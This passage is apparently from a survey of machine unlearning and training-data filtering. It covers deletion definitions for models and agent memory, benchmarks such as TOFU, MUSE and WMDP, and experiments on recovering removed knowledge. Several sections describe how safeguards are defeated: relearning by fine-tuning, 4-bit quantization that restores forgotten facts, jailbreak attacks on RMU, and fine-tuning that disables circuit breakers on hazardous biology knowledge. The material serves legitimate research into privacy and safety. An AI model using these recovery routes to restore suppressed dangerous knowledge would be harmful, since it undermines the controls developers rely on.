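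With 20 shards, a single request affects a twentieth of the data, but the advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight requests scattered at random over 20 shards affect about seven of them on average. For eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

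Accuracy falls more on harder tasks because each model sees so little data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletion requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points. But any personal data in that earlier training lies outside the shards, so SISA can't remove it.

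The method also increases the computation needed for each answer. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) applies SISA to fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model) and finds that the computation per answer rises in proportion to the number of shards. A service that answers millions of questions for each deletion request would use most of its computation on the answers. SISA also doesn't help a company that has already trained a single model on all its data, because the company has to divide the data into shards before training.

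### When matching a retrained model isn't enough

Suppose the hospital published both averages, 40 for four patients and 38 for the remaining three. Anyone could subtract 114 (3 × 38) from 160 (4 × 40) and learn that the patient who withdrew was 46. The deletion was exact, but comparing the two releases reveals the deleted record. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) exclude such attacks from their analysis because, they argue, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That may be a fair reading of the law, but someone with a copy of last night's backup could still compare it with today's memory store and see exactly what Dana wanted to hide.

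Later deletions can also depend on what an earlier model revealed. Chourasia and Shah give an example in which the "model" is the sum of a list of numbers, and an observer wants to know whether the list was {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The first list sums to −1 and the second to 1. Suppose people withdraw all the negative numbers if the sum is negative, and all the positive numbers otherwise. The first list shrinks to {2} and the second to {−2}. The observer sees only the new sum, which is exactly what retraining would give, and can still tell whether the deleted numbers included −1 or 1. In a more realistic version, a published model exposes one member of a small group, and many others in the group then ask for deletion. The group's absence from the next model reveals that the first person belonged to it.

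Gupta and colleagues showed that SISA fails under such requests. In their thought experiment, a dataset contains two copies of every example, and the company splits it at random into three shards. Each shard's model gets right only the examples it trained on, and the system's answer is correct only if two models agree on it. The copies land in different shards about two times in three, so the system gets about two thirds of the examples right. An adversary then deletes those examples. Both copies of every remaining example are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining with a new random split would bring accuracy back to about two thirds, so SISA's output no longer matches a retrained system's.

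Gupta and colleagues confirmed the problem with neural networks on three image datasets. Because networks tend to be most confident about examples they trained on, the researchers guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. They then deleted only the records they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards then did worse than the others more often than chance could explain. Adding modest noise during training defeated the attack with a small loss of accuracy. But the noise was too weak for their proof to apply, and they concede that the proof's constants rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) used the previous model to choose which of two records to delete next. The released models still came closer to exactly retrained models as the sample grew,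 but this measures accuracy rather than what an observer can learn about deleted records.

Requests of this kind are probably normal for AI agents. A user often deletes a memory because the assistant has just mentioned it.

Another problem is that some unlearning algorithms store partial calculations to speed up later deletions, and these can retain traces of a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah prove that such an algorithm can satisfy the standard definition at every release and still reveal the whole record over a long enough series of releases. Their own definition forbids hidden state that deleted records may have influenced. It also requires the output to be indistinguishable from some model that doesn't depend on the deleted record, which need not be a retrained model. An untrained model would pass, as it should, because it contains no information from any record.

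They also prove that if deletion requests can depend on earlier releases, the deleted records are private only if the training algorithm protects the remaining ones. In their bound, the deletion guarantee weakens by one release's privacy loss for each earlier release the requester has seen. A company that limited what its models revealed from the start can therefore offer a stronger deletion guarantee later.

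### Why the final weights prove nothing

The discussion so far has assumed that the company is honest. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) ask whether an inspector could examine a model's weights and catch a company that claims to have retrained the model but has changed nothing.

Standard training updates the weights using the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average effect. For each batch in its training log that contained Dana's chat, the company can therefore search for a substitute without the chat that produces nearly the same update. This gives it a plausible log that leads to the same weights but never includes her chat. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, with errors small enough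 to be mistaken for ordinary hardware noise.

They compare the model to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints a spare to match, hands that over and leaves the castle unchanged. If the same castle could have come from either set of bricks, no one can tell whose bricks it contains by inspecting it.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to define unlearning by the weights alone, and that an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced them. This undermines tests of numerical closeness more than the definition of exact unlearning, which already concerns the distribution that a procedure generates. Bourtoule and colleagues had themselves noted that models trained on different data can have identical weights. Dana therefore can't verify a deletion by having an expert examine the model. Garg and colleagues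 add that a company generally can't prove deletion to a user, since it could have made a secret copy. The same limit applies to prevention, because an empty memory store doesn't prove that the company never kept Dana's message somewhere else.

### Deletion as confidentiality or as control

Garg and colleagues extended the comparison from a model to everything a company does with data. They compare a real world, where a user sends data to the company and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, where the same user sends nothing. The company complies if its memory after the deletion and everything that passed between it and outsiders are identical, or nearly so, in both worlds.

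This is a demanding standard. If a server stores files side by side, deleting one can leave a gap that reveals its size, and in the ideal world there would be no gap. The company must also remove whatever it derived from the data, which Garg and colleagues consider stricter than the GDPR, and it needs good records of where each user's data went. Above all, it can't pass the data to anyone else, because it couldn't make the recipient forget. Garg and colleagues also offer a weaker version for companies that do share data, which requires them to forward deletion requests to the recipients.

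A company that keeps careful records can still miss information derived from a deleted account. Suppose it gives each user a pseudonym computed from the user's name with a secret key. A user registers as Dana, receives the pseudonym Q7, opens a second account under the name Q7, and then deletes the first. The second account still encodes her real name, and the company has no reason to connect the two. Garg and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the user deletes everything she sent.

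Aloni Cohen, Adam Smith, Marika Swanberg and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan (who also worked on the earlier definition) call this approach deletion as confidentiality. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), they argue that it rules out ordinary social services. On a message board, other people read a post before its author deletes it, so deletion can't return the board to the state it would be in if the author had never posted. Their alternative, deletion as control, lets a company use the data freely until someone asks for its deletion. After that, the data may no longer influence what the company does, except through effects it has already had on other people.

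An assistant that looks for a neurologist for Dana has to disclose something about her health to a search engine or a clinic. Deleting the fact later cannot satisfy the confidentiality standard, but it can satisfy the control standard if the assistant erases its own records and stops using the fact. If the fact must never leave the system, the developer has to prevent the assistant from using it. The control standard also fits planted instructions, because the harm comes from the agent following them.

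### Two definitions for memory stores

Information should be easier to delete from a memory store than from a model's weights. Ginart et al. and Guo et al. both note that deletion is trivial for nearest-neighbour methods, which store examples unchanged and look up the closest ones to answer each question. Removing an example removes its influence on all later answers. An agent's memory works in much the same way, except that it also accumulates text derived from other text.

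Olga Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* handles derived text by tracing which messages were in the model's context. It defines the dependence set Dep(m) of a message m as m itself, every reply the model wrote with m in context, every reply written with one of those replies in context, and so on. Deletion must remove all of Dep(m) and keep everything else. Suppose message 1 is Dana's diagnosis and message 2 is the assistant's acknowledgement. The assistant later writes message 4, some travel advice, with message 2 in context, and message 8, a packing list, with message 4 in context. Dep(1) is then {1, 2, 4, 8}. The packing list must be deleted even if the diagnosis was no longer in context when the assistant wrote it, because the list may repeat a warning from the travel advice to carry her tablets.

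Dep(m) is conservative because it counts a message as influenced by m even if the model ignored m. If the software sends the whole conversation with every request, deleting the diagnosis means deleting every later reply, including an unrelated soup recipe. Ohrimenko therefore has the software send only relevant earlier messages. The messages it sends in March determine how many replies Dana loses by deleting the diagnosis in June.

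In another respect the definition isn't cautious enough, because only the model's messages can inherit influence. If Dana pastes the travel advice into a new message of her own, that message falls outside Dep(1). So does any separate mention of her epilepsy, unless her request covers it too. Ohrimenko also accepts hiding the messages from the model instead of physically deleting them. Hiding them wouldn't meet Garg and colleagues' standard, which covers the company's entire memory.

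Zhang and colleagues start from what a reader could infer. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each set S be a smallest combination of other messages that together imply it. A deletion X succeeds if it contains all of D and at least one message from every S:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

Three ordinary records hint at Dana's diagnosis: the question about driving after a seizure (E1), the recurring clinic appointment (E2) and the reminder to take her tablets (E3). Suppose the tablets are lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and an annotator decides that {E1, E2} and {E2, E3} each imply the diagnosis. Once the diagnosis itself has been deleted, deleting E2 is enough because both sets contain it. Deleting only E1 is not enough, because E2 and E3 would still imply the diagnosis. Deleting both E1 and E3 would also work, but it removes two records instead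 of one.

This answer is right only if the list of sets is complete, though. A reader who knows the drug might well combine the question about seizures with the reminder, which would make {E1, E3} a third set. Deleting E2 alone would then not protect the secret, and Dana would have to lose two of the three records. MemCut's designers wrote the secrets themselves, so they could list the combinations, about 16 per secret on average, but nobody has such a list for a real user's memory. The list would also change as new messages arrive and readers get better at inference.

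The two definitions catch different failures. Deleting Dep(1) removes the packing list but leaves the clinic appointment, which was not derived from message 1. Breaking every set removes the appointment but could miss a summary that repeats the diagnosis, unless someone has marked the summary as a disclosure. MemCut guards against this by also deleting everything derived from a deleted message, which requires provenance. A dependable deletion feature needs both approaches.

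### Testing an intake filter in the same way

The same comparison applies to an intake filter. After Dana's conversation, the memory should look as if she had never mentioned her epilepsy. A filter that catches the message before anything else uses it can meet this standard exactly, and there are no derived records to trace. But if the filter replaces the diagnosis with "[health information removed]", anyone reading the memory can still tell that she shared something about her health. And if it screens only what the system writes to memory, the assistant has already read the message, so its replies may repeat the diagnosis and need screening too.

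A filter therefore has to block every mention of the forbidden information. Let r be its recall, the share of forbidden mentions that it blocks, and let n be the number of mentions. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention gets through is 1 − rⁿ. For a hypothetical filter with r = 0.95 and n = 10, that chance is about 40%. Lowering it to 1% would require a recall of about 99.9%.

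Independence is a strong assumption. If Dana always says "my condition", the filter may miss every mention or none. In that extreme case, the chance of a leak is 5% instead of 40%, but a leak exposes all ten mentions.

Under the cut condition, the filter has to block every disclosure, but only one record from each set of evidence. With the original two sets, a filter that blocked each of E1, E2 and E3 half the time would break both sets about 62% of the time. Real filters would probably do much worse, because a clinic appointment looks like any other appointment, and a filter that blocked half of all such records would make the assistant nearly useless.

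Deletion can catch what the filter missed, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. For the same ten mentions, a deletion search that finds 95% of whatever got past the filter lowers the chance that at least one mention survives from 40% to about 2.5%. If the search finds only half of what the filter missed, the chance is about 22%. If it uses the same classifier with the same settings, it finds nothing new and the chance stays at 40%.

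The filter and the deletion search are likely to make the same mistakes when both rely on wording. Zhang and colleagues note that similarity search can miss records connected by the people or organisations in them rather than by similar language. A filter trained on explicit health statements would tend to miss the same records. A search that follows provenance from a message Dana points out doesn't share this weakness, but it can't find a separate mention with no recorded link to that message.

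## Experiments on removing information from model weights

SISA and the proofs for linear models do not help with an already trained large language model, so researchers usually fine-tune the model until it stops producing the unwanted information. The evidence that this kind of unlearning works comes from experiments.

### How the main methods change a model

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log π(y|x), which raises the probability of the answers in the data. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses this on the forget set by minimising

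L_GA = E_f[log π_θ(y|x)],

where θ stands for the weights and E_f for the average over the forget set. If training on Dana's chat made the model more likely to complete "Dana has" with "epilepsy", gradient ascent makes it less likely.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows for a simple classifier that the method keeps making full-sized updates on examples the classifier has already forgotten. The weights keep drifting, and a language model soon writes gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

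Gradient difference (GD) limits the damage by continuing ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + α·L_retain.

Both terms on the right use the ordinary loss, and α sets how much the retain set counts. With α = 0, the method is plain gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term instead. It comes from a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it keeps only the rejected ones:

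L_NPO = (2/β) · E_f[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

Here π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant. NPO's update for each example equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Both r and this multiplier start at 1. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.02 once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, so that example has little further effect on the model. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is still about 0.77 at that point, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Researchers usually also add a retain term to NPO.

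Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it for dangerous technical knowledge, where the aim is to unlearn a whole subject from a limited sample of texts. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the loss is

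L_RMU = E_f‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α·E_r‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²,

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, c is its strength and E_r is the average over the retain set. The c·u term scrambles what later layers receive when the text concerns the forbidden subject. The retain term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's. A variant called CUT replaces the random direction with one that leads from the activations for "You are an expert" in some topic towards those for "You are a novice".

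### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They can compare the result with a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which was never trained on the information to be forgotten because the authors don't exist outside the dataset.

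TOFU compares the two models by their truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right one. The ratio is low when a model has learned the answer. The right answer is reworded because a model may stop repeating the sentence it was trained on but still give the fact a higher probability than the wrong answers. TOFU also tests what the model has retained about the remaining authors, real authors and the wider world. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective at unlearning. NPO, a later method, gave reasonable results even when unlearning half the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

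*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It measures whether a model can continue the forgotten passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an attacker can tell that they were in the training data. It also measures how well the model still answers questions about the retained texts. All the scores except the one for the attacker's test use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the right answer and is scaled here from 0 to 100.

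WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, and left out sensitive details. A low score suggests that the model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score doesn't show that it could help anyone build a weapon. WMDP has no comparison model that was never exposed to the knowledge being removed. An unlearning method succeeds if the score falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on general tests hold steady.

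### Forgotten facts that return with further training

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of removal. If a model has really lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if the true year were 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger designed an experiment.

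In one experiment, researchers made a model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another, so a model that answers the remaining questions correctly must have kept those facts through the unlearning. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on these questions divided by the accuracy the original model reaches after the same training.

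The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and compared GD, RMU and training on random wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Most of the event dates were recovered even after stronger unlearning with RMU, which reduced accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but GD and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so the recovery after those two methods may be little more than guessing. This matters for Dana because a company would probably add users' chats to a model by fine-tuning. But the result comes from one dataset, and Deeb and Roger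 warn that using fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

Later experiments support the warning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that TOFU's fine-tuned facts returned quickly after unlearning with GA, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers. The paper's own method resisted this better, but not as well as a retrained model. An AI judge rated leakage from *BLADE* (2026) at 0.010 on one TOFU task, compared with 0.615 for the next best method and at least 1.23 for six others. Training the model on the forget set again still made BLADE less effective. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP with modest retraining.

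*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that such tests may teach the model the facts again, and that results can change with the format of the questions. The first objection applies to the BLADE test, which retrains the model on the same facts it then measures. Running the same test on a model retrained without those facts, as in *De-attribute to Forget*, shows how much a model can learn from the test itself. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by asking only about facts they left out of the retraining, and their birthday control confirms that this works. However, their test can miss facts that are still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the rest.

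*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence, using Deeb and Roger's test. Standard methods separate forgotten from retained material mainly along the most prominent directions in the activations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. A new method, MCU, also changes less prominent directions, and models treated with it scored markedly lower on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after retraining. Such results need a check for general damage, because the models that recovered least in the TRIAGE experiments had collapsed.

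Unlearned facts can also return without an attacker, because fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks sometimes undoes unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this to similarity in syntax, rather than subject matter, between the fine-tuning data and the forgotten data. If a company made its model unlearn Dana's diagnosis in March and kept updating the model, the diagnosis could return by June without the company noticing.

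### Forgotten facts that return with rounding

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. In a simple version, the software computes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the steps are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 8. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 9.4 and 7.8, and the change survives.

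Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this happens throughout a model. Developers unlearn with very small steps to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights barely move. Across methods that included a retain term, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Their results for MUSE's news articles also show what unlearning costs:

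| Model | Forgotten articles, full precision | Forgotten articles, 4-bit | Retained articles, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GD | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 |

The numbers are ROUGE scores for answers to questions. The model retrained without the forgotten articles still scores 33.1, so the target is that score rather than zero. At full precision, the GD model comes close to it. After rounding, the GD model scores almost as high as the original model with the same rounding.

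Other researchers have since confirmed the effect. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods on TOFU and found no recovery at 8 bits, but substantial recovery at 4 bits for methods that had actually forgotten something. GD had forgotten the most, with an accuracy of 0.008 on the forget set. It also had the largest relative recovery, an 18.9-fold increase to about 0.15, though most answers were still wrong. *QUAIL* (2026) confirmed the explanation by finding that more than 99.9% of weights fell into the same 4-bit step before and after standard unlearning.

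But several newer methods still work after rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports word-for-word memorisation scores after 4-bit quantization of 5.79 for MUSE's news articles and 0.87 for its books, where retrained models scored 20.06 and 14.00. Scores so far below the retrained models' could be a weakness, because an unusually poor continuation of a passage may reveal that somebody removed it. *KUDA* (2026) found that removed knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confines the update to small added matrices, which generally made the unlearning hold up better after rounding. However, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still found more residual memorisation with its method at 4 bits than at 8.

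The problem caused by rounding the weights now looks like an engineering fault that developers can fix, or at least detect by testing the compressed model before release. Further training is harder to defend against, because anyone who has the weights can keep trying to recover the information.

### What unlearning costs

In the table's retained-articles column, deletion lowered scores far more than leaving the forget set out of training did. The model retrained without the forget set scored 55.0, against 55.2 for the model trained on all the articles. GD lowered the score to 34.2, and NPO with a retain term lowered it to 38.6. The missing articles can't explain drops this large, so the unlearning process caused them.

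On WMDP, unlearning harmed general performance less on average. CUT lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. For the larger Yi-34B, MMLU fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the losses were concentrated in related subjects, with sharp drops in virology and computer security. Removing basic virology may make a model safer, but it also makes the model less useful to a medical student. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved specialists, such as virologists.

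Making unlearning survive quantization can do more damage to a model's general performance. Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses larger training steps but changes only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. Combined with GD on the Harry Potter books, it kept word-for-word recall at zero after 4-bit quantization, but a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 and a factual knowledge score from 6.7 to 0. The other combinations lost much less, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the remedy is very sensitive to its settings.

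### What a low score can hide

Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn Dana's chat, then asks it what condition she has, and it doesn't answer "epilepsy". The fact may be gone, so that the model answers as if it had never trained on the chat. The fact may still be in the weights but suppressed, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments. Or the model may have learned to refuse ("I can't discuss that") or to invent an answer ("Dana has asthma"), in which case the fact may also still be in the weights.

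Models often invent an answer to replace a forgotten fact. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave a fabricated answer instead of refusing after unlearning with GD, NPO or a related method. If Dana's employer asked, the asthma answer would keep her secret but spread a false claim about her health. *ReLearn* (2025) gives an example of a better answer. When asked how fans can contact a particular person, a model that has forgotten her email address should say that they can write to her through the usual electronic channels, without giving the address or writing "at at."

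Low word overlap with the original answer doesn't show that unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "always" after gradient ascent and scored near zero, which would appear perfect. In another case, unlearning cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE score (from 0 to 1) from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer still contained the private detail.

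Newer tests therefore assess the meaning of a model's answers. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) separately scores true recall, plausible falsehoods, and unrelated or incoherent text. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that also read images, uses an AI judge to check whether an answer says the information is unavailable and, separately, whether it reveals the truth. These tests detect incoherent and invented answers, but they can't show whether a fact is missing from the model or only suppressed. To distinguish the two, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the model's internal representations with those of a retrained model.

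### Why removing data doesn't control outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, and suppression, which makes particular outputs less likely. A method that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the other.

The experiments on retraining and rounding confirm that suppression can leave the data in the weights. Bogen and colleagues equally emphasise that a model can still be able to produce an output after the data is perfectly removed, because useful models generalise. A model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, since it has learned the format of phone numbers. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image model that can draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its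 training data came from personal photographs.

Health data raise the same problem. Suppose a company retrains its model from scratch without Dana's chats. If someone then mentions her lamotrigine and her question about driving after a seizure, the model can still infer that she has epilepsy from what it learned in other people's texts. Removing more data would prevent this only if it removed much of the model's information about epilepsy, which would harm everyone who asks about the condition.

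This argument limits prevention as much as deletion. Retraining without the data produces exactly the model that a perfect filter would have produced, so a filter can't stop the inference about Dana either. The argument is strongest for general concepts and facts that follow from others. It hardly applies to a random door code, which a model that never saw it could produce only by luck. Even if the argument is right, blocking certain answers probably won't satisfy a law that requires a company to remove data from training, however well the blocking works.

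### Training a new model on the unlearned model's answers

Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), is a promising way to turn suppression into removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can behave as if it lacks an ability and still relearn it quickly. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost exactly. When they taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised student trained on the English-only model's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

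The researchers next replaced the English-only teacher, which a developer wouldn't normally have, with a bilingual model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The students again resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student copies what the teacher does but starts from fresh weights, so it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that the teacher never displays.

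A full distillation costs about as much as training a new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues devised UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them, and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N.

N is random noise, β scales it, and α (here the share of the old weights to discard) runs from 0 to 1. A larger α makes relearning harder, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. SAM and RepNoise, two methods designed to make relearning difficult, became less effective under longer retraining.

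The clearest results come from artificial tasks and models with 100 million parameters. On WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

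Distillation is better suited to removing dangerous subjects than to handling individual deletion requests. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and adding an unlearning step first would cost them little. But no company will spend more than half the cost of pretraining to delete Dana's diagnosis. It would have to collect requests and apply them to the next model, and until then the diagnosis would remain in the current one.

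Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model hard to retrain, with mixed results so far. After searching widely for effective training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much information from a model protected with RepNoise as from an unprotected one. They add that the developers of TAR, another such method, found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's parameters. MCU's better results on WMDP suggest that progress is possible, but other researchers need to test MCU against attacks designed to defeat it.

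### When suppression may be enough

Most people who use commercial models can only exchange text with them through an app or a programming interface, so they can't retrain the weights or change their precision. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accepts that suppressing information can work against these users under ordinary conditions, though not against people who have the weights. Li and colleagues designed their WMDP evaluation around users without access to the weights. A prompt-search attack broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but still drew only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Deeb and Roger, who use a much stricter test, concede that safety may not require removing the information.

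This defence depends on how well the model withstands unusual prompts. Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people broke RMU with hand-written attacks, although it had resisted automated ones. Newer methods also leak information. In the jailbreak tests in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, the paper's own method had a leakage rate of 11.6%, and two others had rates of 16.5% and 19.8%. The provider must also keep its weights secure and screen any fine-tuning it offers customers, because outsiders who can fine-tune the model can bring the removed facts back.

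Some methods filter the model's input, reasoning or output instead of changing its weights. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods preserve general ability but may only hide what the model still represents internally. This can be a reasonable trade-off for a provider that never releases its weights, and the European Commission's draft exception for sensitive data would allow a version of it where removal takes disproportionate effort. But the provider still holds Dana's diagnosis, so her privacy depends on its employees, its security and any court with power over it. If the provider publishes the weights, it can no longer control who retrains them.

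## Experiments on keeping information out of training data

Developers can also keep forbidden texts out of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of documents. Researchers test such filters by training otherwise identical models on the full collection and on a filtered copy, then trying to teach the filtered model the information it missed. If the filter catches everything, the resulting model has never seen the forbidden texts, which is the condition unlearning is meant to approximate.

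### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared filtering training data with adding safeguards after training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter first checked each document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on dangerous areas of biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. An optional second stage used a small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, to check the rest and release those it judged harmless.

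The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final part that used more specialised text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final part only, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, even when the classifier was used in both parts.

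| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biothreat questions, which come from WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second column of scores, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and both filtered models fell to roughly the level of guessing. The above-chance scores in the first column may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology. General ability, measured as the average score on four standard tests, barely changed.

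The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its activations. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled this safeguard, but it did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

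Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data helps protect information about weapons research, but not facts that anyone can look up.

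Researchers also disagree about what the resistance means. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the released models again and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse when they changed how the weights were represented without changing the model's answers. Their attacks show that slow relearning can't prove that information is absent, but they lasted only 293 steps, so they don't overturn the result for 10,000 steps.

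### How quickly filtered models catch up

Other experiments give very different figures for how quickly a filtered model learns the withheld material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) withheld biology articles from a small model trained on Wikipedia. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) withheld medical documents from a larger model trained on educational web pages. Both counted how many tokens of text on the withheld subject the filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

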